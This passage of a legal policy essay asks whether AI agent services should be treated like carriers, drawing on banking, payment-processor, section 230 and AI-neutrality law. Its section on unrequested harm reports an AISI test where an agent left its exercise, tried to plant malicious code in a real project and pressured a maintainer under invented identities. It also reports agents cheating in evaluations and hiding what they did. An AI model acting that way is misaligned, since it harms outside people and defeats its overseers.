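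The law forbids the bank to tell the man that it has reported him, because a warned suspect could move the money or run. An employee who deliberately tells him commits a federal crime. The law also protects banks from lawsuits over their reports. A bank customer cannot correct a mistaken report because he never learns that it exists, whereas the florist whose photograph a web host takes down can send a counter-notice.

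### Supervision and penalties

FinCEN writes most of the rules, and bank supervisors such as the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) check whether banks follow them. GAO found that examiners cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for violations each year from fiscal year 2015 through 2018. Only a small percentage of those violations were weaknesses in a bank's compliance programme, which can oblige an agency to take formal action.

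Large penalties are rare. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists three, on a casino, a cash-transport company and TD Bank, totaling more than $1.3 billion, nearly all of it from TD. The bank also pleaded guilty to criminal charges in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion in all. Prosecutors said that for six years it had left about 92% of its transaction volume out of its automatic monitoring, and that criminals had moved more than $670 million through its accounts. Banks risk nothing comparable when they file too many reports or close an honest customer's account.

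In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed that once a bank has properly set up its programme, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures. The aim is to judge banks by whether their work helps stop crime rather than by their paperwork. Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) notes that the basic structure of the duties would stay the same.

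### Processors and their merchants

Most merchants get access to the card networks, which they need to accept cards, through a payment processor such as Stripe or Square. The processor's customer is the merchant, but the cardholder loses money when a merchant is dishonest. An agent provider is in a similar position when its customer uses an agent to defraud a third party.

The most detailed duties here come from contracts. Visa and Mastercard set rules for the banks in their networks, and the banks pass them on to processors. Before accepting a merchant, a processor must learn who the merchant is, where it is located and what it sells, and check it against a list of merchants that the networks have excluded. Afterwards the processor watches for signs of fraud, such as a high chargeback rate (the share of payments that cardholders dispute). If it finds fraud, it must cut the merchant off and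 report the reason to the networks.

Public law adds liability, mainly through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Under eCFR's *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2010), nobody may substantially assist a telemarketer while knowing, or "consciously" avoiding knowing, that the telemarketer is breaking the rule's main provisions. A processor that suspects fraud and decides not to look is therefore liable, but one that carelessly misses a clue is not.

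The Eleventh Circuit applied the test in *Federal Trade Comm'r v. Universal Processing Services of Wisconsin, LLC* (2017) to a group called Treasure Your Success. The group made automated calls offering to lower people's credit card interest rates for $600 to $1,000, and took more than $2.5 million for a service it could not provide. Universal, a payment processor, opened an account for the group although two of the group's owners had serious credit delinquencies. Universal's president approved a second account even after cardholders had disputed so many charges that Mastercard noticed. The court held Universal liable, together with the fraudsters, for the $1,734,972 that customers had not already got back.

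In its *Reply Brief* (2018), Universal Processing Services asked the Supreme Court to take the case, objecting that the FTC could now find any solvent "passive intermediary" and make it pay for a merchant's fraud. The Court declined. The objection is partly right, since a processor earns only a fee on each payment but can owe the whole loss. Under the appeals court's ruling, however, a processor owes nothing unless it knew of the fraud or deliberately avoided knowing. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended the FTC's power to recover money under the provision the appeals court had used, but the agency can still seek refunds by another route when a company breaks the telemarketing rule.

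The FTC also treats some payment processing as an unfair practice, even outside telemarketing. In September 2026 it accused the processor Nuvei of handling more than $30 million for Reimage, an offshore tech support scam, from 2017 to 2023. Nuvei's staff had allegedly called the business "very bad". The company agreed to pay $4.85 million and to screen and monitor its clients, according to the FTC. Another processor, Paddle, had settled similar claims in June 2025 for $5 million and also agreed to screen clients (FTC (2025)). Courts can enforce such duties years later. National Law Review's *FTC Obtains $6.5 Million Contempt Sanction Against Payment Processor* (2026) describes a company that a court penalised in May for breaking a 2015 settlement.

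In the Nuvei case, the FTC adopted a formal position on what a processor must know. Ferguson and Meador (2026) wrote in *Joint Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson and Commissioner Mark R. Meador* that even a processor that applies every standard check will sometimes accept a dishonest merchant, and that if this made it liable, processors would refuse all but the best-established merchants. The agency will therefore have to prove that the processor knew, should have known or consciously avoided knowing about the wrongdoing. It will also assume that a processor knew whatever it would have discovered by making the checks that the card networks require. A private contract therefore sets what a reasonable company is expected to have known, and a processor that skips the checks cannot plead ignorance. Nuvei settled, so no court ruled on this reading in its case.

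The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 gave payment firms a narrower task. It forbids gambling businesses from knowingly accepting payments for illegal online bets, and federal rules made under it require payment systems to have procedures to identify and block those payments. Card networks can do this with one code for gambling merchants and another for payments where the cardholder is not physically present. The cardholder's bank can refuse a payment that carries both codes. A bank is not liable for blocking a payment it reasonably believed was illegal, even if the payment was lawful. After New Jersey legalised online casinos in 2013, many banks kept declining card payments to them because accepting an illegal payment was riskier than refusing a lawful one.

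### What the checks cost

In a 2020 study, GAO estimated what 11 banks spent on Bank Secrecy Act compliance in 2018. It counted staff, software and outside contractors, but not indirect costs such as office space. The totals ranged from about $14,000 at a tiny credit union to about $21 million at one of the largest banks. Compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest banks and 0.6% at the three largest. GAO chose the banks to differ in size and type, so the figures do not represent American banks in general.

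| Bank, by total assets | Customer checks, per new account | Suspicious activity reports filed in 2018 | Cost of each report |
|---|---|---|---|
| $101 billion or more | $44 | 3,712 | $1,325 |
| $51–100 billion | $6 | 6,757 | $499 |
| $501–600 million | $17 | 9 | $4,088 |
| $401–500 million | $5 | 51 | $309 |
| $101–200 million | $18 | 2 | $17,773 |

Checking a new customer cost $15 on average across the 11 banks. Monitoring customers cheaply afterwards was much harder. Monitoring customers and investigating alerts made up about 83% of the cost of suspicious activity reporting, while writing and filing the reports made up only 7%. The bank that filed nine reports had looked at about 7,000 alerts and investigated 60 of them.

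The cost of a report also depends on what it is about. The bank that paid $309 per report mostly reported customers who split cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 limit, and each case took less than two hours. The bank that paid $17,773 per report had two cases of possible fraud against older customers, which took about 80 hours each.

The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* reports the trade body's 2018 survey of 19 members, all with assets of about $50 billion or more. They employed over 14,000 people on this work and spent about $2.4 billion. In 2017 they reviewed some 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports, about one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the institute told FinCEN in 2024 that a report took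 21.41 hours on average, ten times the agency's own estimate. The institute wants lighter rules, so it had an interest in reporting high costs and few results, but GAO's figures also show that most of the effort goes on alerts that lead nowhere.

### What investigators got for it

The 4% figure understates how much investigators use the reports, because investigators can read them without contacting the bank. Officials searched FinCEN's database of these reports more than 63.9 million times in the 2025 fiscal year. Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, and 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions.

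FinCEN defends the system mainly by pointing to criminal cases. Between 2023 and 2025, an average of 88.6% of the investigations that the tax authority's criminal division recommended for prosecution had at least one Bank Secrecy Act filing about the main suspect. In 2025 the FBI arrested 5,957 people with links to such filings. These figures show that reports often exist on the people being investigated, but they are weaker evidence of how much the reports helped. A restaurant owner who banks a lot of cash will have filings about him whether or not he evades tax. A better measure of new leads is the share of the division's investigations that began with a filing, which was 11.7% in 2025.

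Surveys of users are also favourable, though their quality varies. GAO designed the survey for its 2020 study to represent staff at six federal agencies, and more than 72% said they had used the reports in investigations from 2015 to 2018. GAO later pointed out that FinCEN's own surveys from 2018 to 2022 had response rates of only 2 to 10%. About 90% of those who answered the 2025 survey said the data had helped them find new leads, but satisfied users may have been more likely to reply.

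The benefit to victims is easier to see. FinCEN runs a programme that asks foreign authorities to stop stolen money before it disappears. In the 2025 fiscal year it received reports of more than $362.6 million in losses, and its partners froze about half of that and returned $95.5 million. Roughly half of the frozen money came from business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as a supplier or colleague to trick a company into paying. The bookkeepers in case A would want this kind of help.

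The cash reports are harder to defend. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and never raised it. GAO calculated in 2024 that the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had kept up with inflation. Adjusting it that way would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90% a year since 2014. Law enforcement agencies accessed only a small percentage of these reports, but they do not pay for them, so they have little reason to give any up. They told GAO in 2020 that they would lose useful information even if the threshold were only doubled.

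### Whole groups without accounts

All but the largest of the 11 banks in GAO's 2020 study saved money by avoiding certain products, places or customers. A bank that refuses a whole group doesn't have to pay to find out which of its members are honest. At least six of the banks would not open accounts for money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and firms that send money abroad. One community bank explained that these accounts did not earn enough to pay for the monitoring. Another decided against a branch near a college because it would have had to monitor so many international students.

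Broader surveys found a similar pattern. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) reported that 40 of the 86 responding banks that served money transmitters had closed at least one transmitter's account for money-laundering reasons between 2014 and 2016. Often the customer had not supplied information the bank needed, so some of these closures were what the rules intended. Near the Mexican border, GAO estimated that 80% of banks (plus or minus 11 percentage points) had closed accounts over money-laundering risk. Neither figure shows how many of the customers had done anything wrong. A closed account may push a transmitter's clients, many of them migrants sending wages home, towards cash couriers whose transfers no bank monitors.

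### Operation Choke Point

The Justice Department began Operation Choke Point in 2013 to find banks and processors that were helping fraudulent merchants take money from people's accounts. It issued more than 50 subpoenas. In January 2014 Four Oaks Bank, in North Carolina, agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle claims that it had ignored signs of fraud among a processor's clients, many of them payday lenders. The department's reasoning was similar to the FTC's, that fraudsters who cannot collect payments have little reason to continue.

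A separate FDIC document brought lawful businesses under suspicion. In 2011 the agency published examples of merchant categories that it associated with high-risk activity, listing payday loans, ammunition, coins and tobacco alongside outright scams. Payday lenders and gun dealers complained that banks were closing their accounts because of the list. The FDIC withdrew it in 2014, and the Justice Department said in 2017 that the operation was over. The FDIC's inspector general found no evidence that the agency used the list to target banks, but some bank executives had read it as a warning not to deal with those merchants. It is unclear how many lawful businesses lost accounts as a result.

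A supervisor's published list of risky trades can be enough to make banks drop a kind of customer, even without an order, because banks know that the same agency examines them every year or so. FedEx had asked the government for the names of particular illegal shippers, but the banks received only categories, and they could not tell from a category which payday lenders were frauds.

### The fair banking order

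On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on fair banking. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Guarantees Fair Banking for All Americans* (2025) says the order directs regulators to remove "reputational risk" from their guidance and examination manuals. That term had let examiners criticise a bank for having unpopular customers, even if those customers obeyed the law and paid their debts. DLA Piper's *“Fair banking” Executive Order targets politicized debanking and reputational risk* (2025) explains that the order opposes refusing service because of a customer's political or religious beliefs or lawful business activities. Nelson and Moran's *Executive Order Briefing* (2025) adds that agencies had to review past practices, see that affected clients were reinstated and produce a strategy within 180 days.

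The campaign reached payment firms on 26 March 2026, when the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe. He warned that they might break the law by cutting off customers in ways that conflict with their own terms of service or customers' reasonable expectations. He also objected to networks that "turn a blind eye" when banks drop customers over their views, so Visa and Mastercard had to watch their member banks too (American Banker's *FTC warns payment giants against political debanking*). Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Warning Letters Signal Continued Federal Focus on Debanking and Financial Access* (2026) describes the letters as part of a wider effort that also involves the Small Business Administration and the regulator of national banks.

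The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) objected, in a memo also published on Mondaq as *FTC Issues Debanking Warning Letters to Payment Industry*, that payment firms are not public utilities and have to decide whom to deal with. The government had made them "gatekeepers" responsible for keeping criminals out. About five months after the letters, the FTC brought its case against Nuvei for accepting merchants it should have kept out, under the same general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. The two demands are compatible in principle, because one concerns fraud and the other concerns beliefs and lawful trades. But a processor deciding whether to serve a new seller of political merchandise with a rising chargeback rate could now be investigated whichever way it decides.

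### The games that disappeared from Steam

In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, published an open letter urging payment companies to stop processing payments for platforms that sold games about rape and incest. Within a week Valve, which owns Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks. It removed hundreds of games. Itch.io, a marketplace for independent developers, then hid all its adult games from search and browsing while it reviewed them. This affected thousands of games, many of which had no themes like those in the letter. Itch.io soon made the free games searchable again because they involved no payments, but it removed some games permanently. No American court or regulator had found the games illegal.

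Mastercard denied responsibility, saying that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that its processors had rejected its policy of selling any legal game and had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage the company's brand. Both accounts may be accurate. Mastercard wrote a vague rule, and the processors read it cautiously because they could lose access to the network if they broke it.

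The FTC's warning letters would not necessarily have helped the developers. The FTC asks whether a company followed its own terms, and a payment network whose terms let it protect its brand can refuse a lot of business without breaking them. The developers also had contracts with Steam or itch.io but not with Mastercard or the processors, so they had nobody to appeal to at the companies whose rules had led to their lost sales.

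## Is an AI agent service enough like a carrier to be treated as one?

A carrier takes something from a customer and delivers it unchanged to a place the customer names. An AI agent service also serves the public and follows customers' instructions, but its model usually decides how to do the job and writes whatever the job requires. How much this weakens the comparison depends on which company is being compared to a carrier, since several may contribute to one agent's work. A cloud company rents out the servers and storage, a model developer sells access to the model alone, and an agent provider sells the finished service built around it.

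### Hosting, bare models and finished agents

The questions in this table come from the legal tests for carriers and conduits.

| | Hosting | Bare model | Finished agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the action? | The customer | The customer's software, with each request | The customer sets the task, and the agent starts most of the steps |
| Who chooses the recipient or the method? | The customer | The customer's software | Often the agent |
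| Does the content stay unchanged? | Yes | No, the model writes something new | Only if the customer supplies the finished text |
| Can the company see the content? | Usually only by searching customers' files | Its systems process every request, but it may not know who the end user is | Its systems process the instruction, the web pages and the results |
| Does it serve the public on standard terms? | Usually | Usually | Yes for consumer services, no for agents built under negotiated contracts |

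Hosting is the closest match to a carrier's service. In case B, where an agent deleted another company's files to save money, the cloud company stored the files unchanged and erased them when someone with a valid login told it to. It would have done the same for a human, and probably could not have told whether the instruction came from a human or an agent.

A bare model is less like a carrier, because it composes an answer instead of passing on the customer's words. But the developer doesn't act on that answer. If the model returns a command to delete files, the customer's own software carries it out. Like Cox, the developer may also be unable to identify its business customers' users.

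The finished agent is harder to classify. Couriers have always chosen their own routes, so a business can choose how to do a job and still be a carrier. Choosing the destination is different, because the Communications Act defines telecommunications as transmission between points the customer chooses. In case A the fraudster supplied all 5,000 addresses, but the accountant who wanted a printer let her dot choose the shop. The same service could therefore meet that condition for one task and not for another.

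An agent's effect on content also varies by task. An agent that forwards a finished letter does not change it, but one that drafts the letter creates what it carries, which Ohio's judges said traditional carriers do not do. The NARUC court applied carrier status to activities rather than companies, so a court could in theory treat forwarding and drafting differently, although most useful tasks involve both.

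A carrier would have to open a package to learn what is in it, but an agent provider's systems must process the customer's words to do the job. That makes checking easier for the provider, but it doesn't expose every lie. For example, a demand for $380 for toner looks the same whether or not anyone ordered the toner.

### The agent as the customer's tool

The best legal support for treating providers like carriers came from a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, which makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers. In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to stop the assistant from accessing Amazon's shop.

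The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the order on 4 August. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the court concluded the person accessing Amazon's computers was the user, not Perplexity. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, agrees that users operate the tool. On that view, Perplexity resembles the telephone company that leased Jackson the equipment for his recordings about the bishop.

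The judges limited the ruling to access under the hacking laws, and said they were not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability in other contexts, "including tort claims". The result also depended on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site, according to the opinion as quoted in *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. Each of OpenAI's dots has its own computer, so if OpenAI runs that computer, a shop could argue that OpenAI itself is visiting the shop's site.

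Even in Comet's case, the judges might have chosen another analogy. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user could be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter, and said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy", according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia. Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, expects courts to look closely at what each provider does to help its users. He expects them to hold that a provider becomes the legally relevant actor once it crosses a line that nobody has yet defined.

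Another argument for treating agents as tools is practical. Millions of people use them for errands, and a provider cannot foresee what each customer will do. The Supreme Court protected Cox and Twitter largely because they offered ordinary services to everyone and did nothing special for the wrongdoers. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026), written for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, argues that a newspaper can check each sentence before printing it but an AI developer cannot, so a developer facing broad liability would probably stop its models from discussing whole subjects.

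OpenAI has used this kind of argument in court. A woman is suing it in Florida over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's reply that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A courier delivering a sealed box can make the same argument, but OpenAI's systems had processed the conversation.

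In a case about fraudulent Facebook advertisements, Meta objected that no employee had looked at them because its review was automatic. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the judge's answer that Meta chose to use automatic tools and could not now claim "it had no idea what was going on". Goldman thinks the question of when a machine "knows" something deserved more careful treatment. If courts followed the judge, an agent provider could rarely plead ignorance, since software does nearly all of its work.

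### The provider as the one who acts

The objection to the tool comparison is that the customer in case A wrote one instruction, and the provider's model wrote the 5,000 letters. If the provider had employed fifty typists to compose and post the letters, nobody would call it a carrier. *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* (MacCarthy, 2025) generalizes this into the principle that a company should be liable for a chatbot's advice whenever a human who gave the same advice would be.

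His principle is less harsh on providers than it sounds, because it would also give them a human's defences. A typist who reasonably believed the toner orders were real would not be part of the fraud. The provider's liability in case A would depend on whether a reasonable typist would have noticed something wrong, such as 5,000 invoices without matching orders.

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders draw on an older distinction between carriers and publishers in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026). Carriers such as telephone companies transmit whatever people say and are not liable for it, whereas publishers such as newspapers choose their words and are liable for them. Internet companies have claimed to be whichever suited them, and section 230 let them do so. A website that showed the newest posts first behaved much like a carrier, but one that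 used algorithms to choose what people saw acted more like a publisher.

Schneier and Sanders think an AI that rewrites other people's words is no longer acting as a carrier. They wrote after a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, which the court called "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The court rejected Google's defence that users could check the summaries themselves. Schneier and Sanders conclude that AI agents are agents of the person or organisation that deploys them, and that a company should answer for an agent's statements and contracts as it would for an employee's. They accept that this might make some agent products unprofitable, since no law requires society to accommodate untrustworthy systems.

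Their argument works best where a company puts an AI in front of the public to speak for it. It is less clear who deploys a personal agent. The customer chose it and gave it a task, while the provider built and runs it, so the rule could make either responsible for the forged invoices. The two categories also leave out businesses such as bookshops and CompuServe, whose liability for a libel depended on what they knew or had reason to know.

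A publisher is also not always liable for what it prints. Tone relies on a case about two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after trusting an encyclopedia that wrongly described a mushroom as safe. The Ninth Circuit held that the encyclopedia's publisher had no duty to check its accuracy. So a court could agree with Schneier and Sanders that an AI company is a publisher and still reject a claim over bad advice, though a claim for libel would be different.

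People on this side of the argument most often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow that, and the airline refused the refund. It argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia disagreed. As the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit summarises the tribunal's reasoning, a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether a fixed page or a chatbot supplies it. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned what a company told its own customer, whereas the 5,000 firms and the owner of the deleted files were strangers to the provider.

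California has since ruled out Air Canada's argument by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". If the owner of the files in case B sued there, neither the provider nor its customer could use that defence. The owner would still have to prove carelessness or some other ground of liability, and the defendants could still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault. AB 316 does not specify how the developer, the provider and the customer should divide the loss.

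### Why section 230 may not cover an agent's words

Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided, so it covers an agent's output only if that output counts as someone else's. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, thinks a company that helps create the content has no protection, according to Reason. The opposing argument is that a model only rearranges words that other people wrote. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has answered that people do this whenever they speak, and are still liable for libels they assemble from familiar words, according to an article in the Daily Journal.

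In October 2025 Fortune reported that no court had yet ruled on the question. Character.AI, a chatbot company facing a lawsuit over harm to a young user, had not raised section 230 as a defence.

A federal judge in California issued two relevant rulings on 24 March 2026, both in cases brought by investors who had lost money to fraudsters advertising Chinese penny stocks on Facebook. In Bouck v. Meta, the investors alleged that Meta's AI advertising tool had written some of the false text. An advertiser could tell the tool that he wanted to promise huge weekly returns, and it would produce advertisements with new text and pictures. The judge refused to dismiss the case under section 230 because, although the fraudsters had supplied the inspiration, the language was "still the creation of Meta". In Suddeth v. Meta, the investors complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements,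 and the judge dismissed the case because the fraudsters had created the content.

The Bouck investors still lost. In June the judge held that if Meta had made false statements that led people to buy shares, the case was really about securities fraud, and a federal statute barred the investors from bringing it under state law. No court decided whether Meta's tool had written the text. The section 230 ruling is therefore a sign of how judges may read the section, but not a finding of liability. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the section to generative AI when defendants seek early dismissal.

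A provider without section 230 protection can still win the lawsuit. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that OpenAI won a Georgia defamation case in May 2025 under ordinary defamation law, partly because it had warned users about errors and worked to reduce them. In July 2026 a Delaware judge, also applying ordinary defamation law, let the activist Robby Starbuck continue his suit over false sexual assault accusations by Google's Bard chatbot (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026)). Without section 230, a provider mainly loses the chance to end a case early. Early dismissal has become less certain even for companies with a good section 230 defence, because the Ninth Circuit held in August that the section protects against liability but not against being sued. Masnick (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove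 The Part That Actually Mattered* that ending weak cases quickly was the law's main benefit.

Under the reasoning in Bouck, section 230 would not protect the provider in case A for the letters its model composed. The provider would probably be protected if the fraudster had instead pasted in a finished invoice and asked the agent to send it. Cases B and C hardly raise the issue, since a company that deletes files or pays the wrong account has not published anything.

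Tone accepts a similar boundary for free speech. He thinks constitutional protection may weaken when a lawsuit concerns an AI system's actions rather than its speech, and ordinary tort law can then apply. Because one model may both answer questions and act, he expects the boundary to fall within a single system.

### Harm that nobody asked for

Shipping declarations, robocall plans and bank monitoring are all meant to detect problems that come from the customer. They suit case A, where the provider is honest and the customer is not. In case B, the customer is honest and the instruction is lawful, but harm comes from the method the agent chooses.

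A more serious example came from a test in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, went outside the exercise and tried to insert malicious code into a real, public software project. The agent used several invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, nine of which used Mythos 5.

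AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, which ordinary customers cannot do. In some runs, a faulty task description also made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules, though the agent misbehaved in other runs where it had what it needed. The incident shows that an agent can do this, but not how often one would do it for a paying customer.

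Checking the customer would not have helped. AISI is a government institute with a lawful task, so its account and instruction would have passed any review. AISI's security staff noticed the problem only when data began leaving the test system by an unusual route.

Asking the agent would not have been a reliable check either. A follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), replayed the incident with simulated tools, so nothing could reach a real person. The researchers edited the model's notes to add evidence that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. The more evidence they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked directly, that the attack would hurt a real person. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every trial, even with 16 such edits. After they added a section to its notes telling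 it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. Most of the other models they tested showed a similar gap between answers and conduct.

Such severe cases seem to be rare. Anthropic disclosed four other incidents in which its models broke into real companies' systems after a misconfiguration connected supposedly closed tests to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, and found nothing else as bad. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 documented incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and hid something. People report only the incidents they notice, so the list can't show how often such incidents happen.

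Smaller violations are common, at least in tests. Every leading model in UK AISI's hacking evaluations tried to cheat, The Decoder reported, and some noted the rule before breaking it. AISI had not prompted any of them to cheat, and its automated monitor may have missed some cases. But models differ. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays of the July incident, although Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected a test. A carrier has little influence over how many of its customers are dishonest, but an agent provider can choose its model.

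Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, rejects the description of these systems as "rogue" because he thinks they do literally what people asked, which is to reach a goal by any means necessary. But AISI's staff specified only the goal. They had not forbidden the agent to manipulate people, because they had not thought a model trained to behave well would need to be told. The software company in case B could say the same about deleting a client's files. The dispute is therefore over whether the risk of an incomplete instruction falls on the customer who gave it or the provider whose agent acted badly on it.

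Existing law may leave the victim unable to hold either the user or the developer liable. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user gave a general, lawful instruction and didn't know about the copying. The developer can say that its product has many lawful uses, and the victim can't sue the software.

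Carrier law never had that gap. If a courier company's driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the company is liable, however little it knew about the parcels in the van. Carrier status protects a business against claims about its customers' cargo, and the deletion in case B looks more like careless driving than a problem with the cargo. To prevent it, a provider would have to monitor its own agent's work, and rules about knowing the customer don't require that.

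## Must an agent service take every customer, and must websites admit its agents?

American businesses can generally choose their customers, subject to anti-discrimination laws. That freedom extends to agent providers, the developers whose models they use and the websites their agents visit. Two proposals from 2026 would limit it. One would bar model developers from discriminating among the companies that buy access to their models, and the other would require large online platforms to admit customers' agents. Agent providers would gain from both, since they buy access to models and send agents to other companies' sites. Neither proposal would require a provider to supply an agent to everyone who asks.

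### Windsurf and the neutrality proposal

Windsurf makes an agent that writes and reviews software. By April 2025 its sales were running at $100 million a year, and it relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models. In early May the press reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later Anthropic told Windsurf that it would cut off its access to Claude within five days, and some frustrated users left for other coding tools. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company was saving capacity for lasting partnerships. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said more bluntly that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The sale to OpenAI then fell through, and another company bought Windsurf.

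In *AI Neutrality*, a report for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) use the Windsurf case to argue for a federal law. Anthropic was both Windsurf's supplier and its competitor, because it also sells its own coding agent, Claude Code. They add that in January 2026 Anthropic reportedly restricted a rival developer, xAI, from using Claude through Cursor, a coding tool made by another Anthropic customer.

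Their sample law starts with a general conduct rule modelled on the telephone provisions of the 1934 Communications Act. A developer that sells access to a model could not engage in "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers in price, access, speed or reliability. The rule would cover the developer's own products and the companies it invests in, so Anthropic could not give Claude Code faster service than a comparable outside tool. Developers could still sell a faster service at a higher price, as long as they offered it fairly.

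The sample law also bans some practices outright. A developer could not force customers to buy an unrelated product with the model, reserve scarce computing power for its affiliates, or charge customers for switching to another model. It could not use an app's confidential business information to compete with that app. It would have to publish its prices, service policies and policies on refusing service.

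Ramzanali and Rajan think these rules would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. Whether they would have depends on what "similarly situated" means. Anthropic could have argued that a company about to be bought by its main competitor was in a different situation from other customers, and the sample text does not settle the point.

### Which layers of AI resemble a utility?

The proposal covers model developers because Ramzanali and Rajan see AI as four layers (chips, cloud computing, models and applications), each dependent on those below it. Sitaraman (2026), who directs the Vanderbilt group, also asks in *AI as a Public Utility* which layers warrant regulation and which legal tools suit each. Utility law once covered businesses as different as railways, grain elevators and blacksmiths who shoed horses. In his account, lawmakers identified utilities by family resemblance rather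 than by a strict test.

He says that utilities usually supply something other activities need, and that they sell services rather than goods. Something also limits competition among them, such as high fixed costs that leave room for only a few firms, a network that becomes more valuable as more people join, or the expense of switching suppliers.

Models and cloud computing fit this description fairly well, since thousands of companies build on them and few firms can afford to supply them. Personal agents fit it less well today, since the accountant in Ohio who bought a printer through her dot could have ordered it herself or used a rival agent. But switching could become harder once an agent holds years of someone's passwords, preferences and correspondence. A rule that let customers take those records elsewhere might then help more than a duty to serve. Sitaraman stresses that utility law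 never applied the same rules to every industry.

### Is competition enough?

Some investors and other critics of neutrality rules argue that no developer can exploit its customers for long, because a competitor may release a better model at any time. The market figures that Ramzanali and Rajan cite partly support this argument. OpenAI's share of business spending on access to models fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose to 40%. Windsurf survived, and its users can now choose among more than 20 models.

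Ramzanali and Rajan answer that the market may produce a "serial monopoly", in which each leader abuses its position until the next one replaces it. A start-up can lose its customers in a few weeks, so it gains little from the prospect of a fairer market next year. Windsurf's experience supports that answer but also suggests a milder remedy, a rule requiring notice. A few months' notice would have let the company move its users to other models, and nobody would have to decide which prices were unreasonable.

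Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, point to railways and telephone companies, which had to serve competitors as well as friends. Wheeler is a former chairman of the FCC, and a court struck down that agency's neutrality rules for broadband. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already prohibits this kind of favouritism by large digital platforms, but Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

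### Refusing fraudsters under a duty to serve

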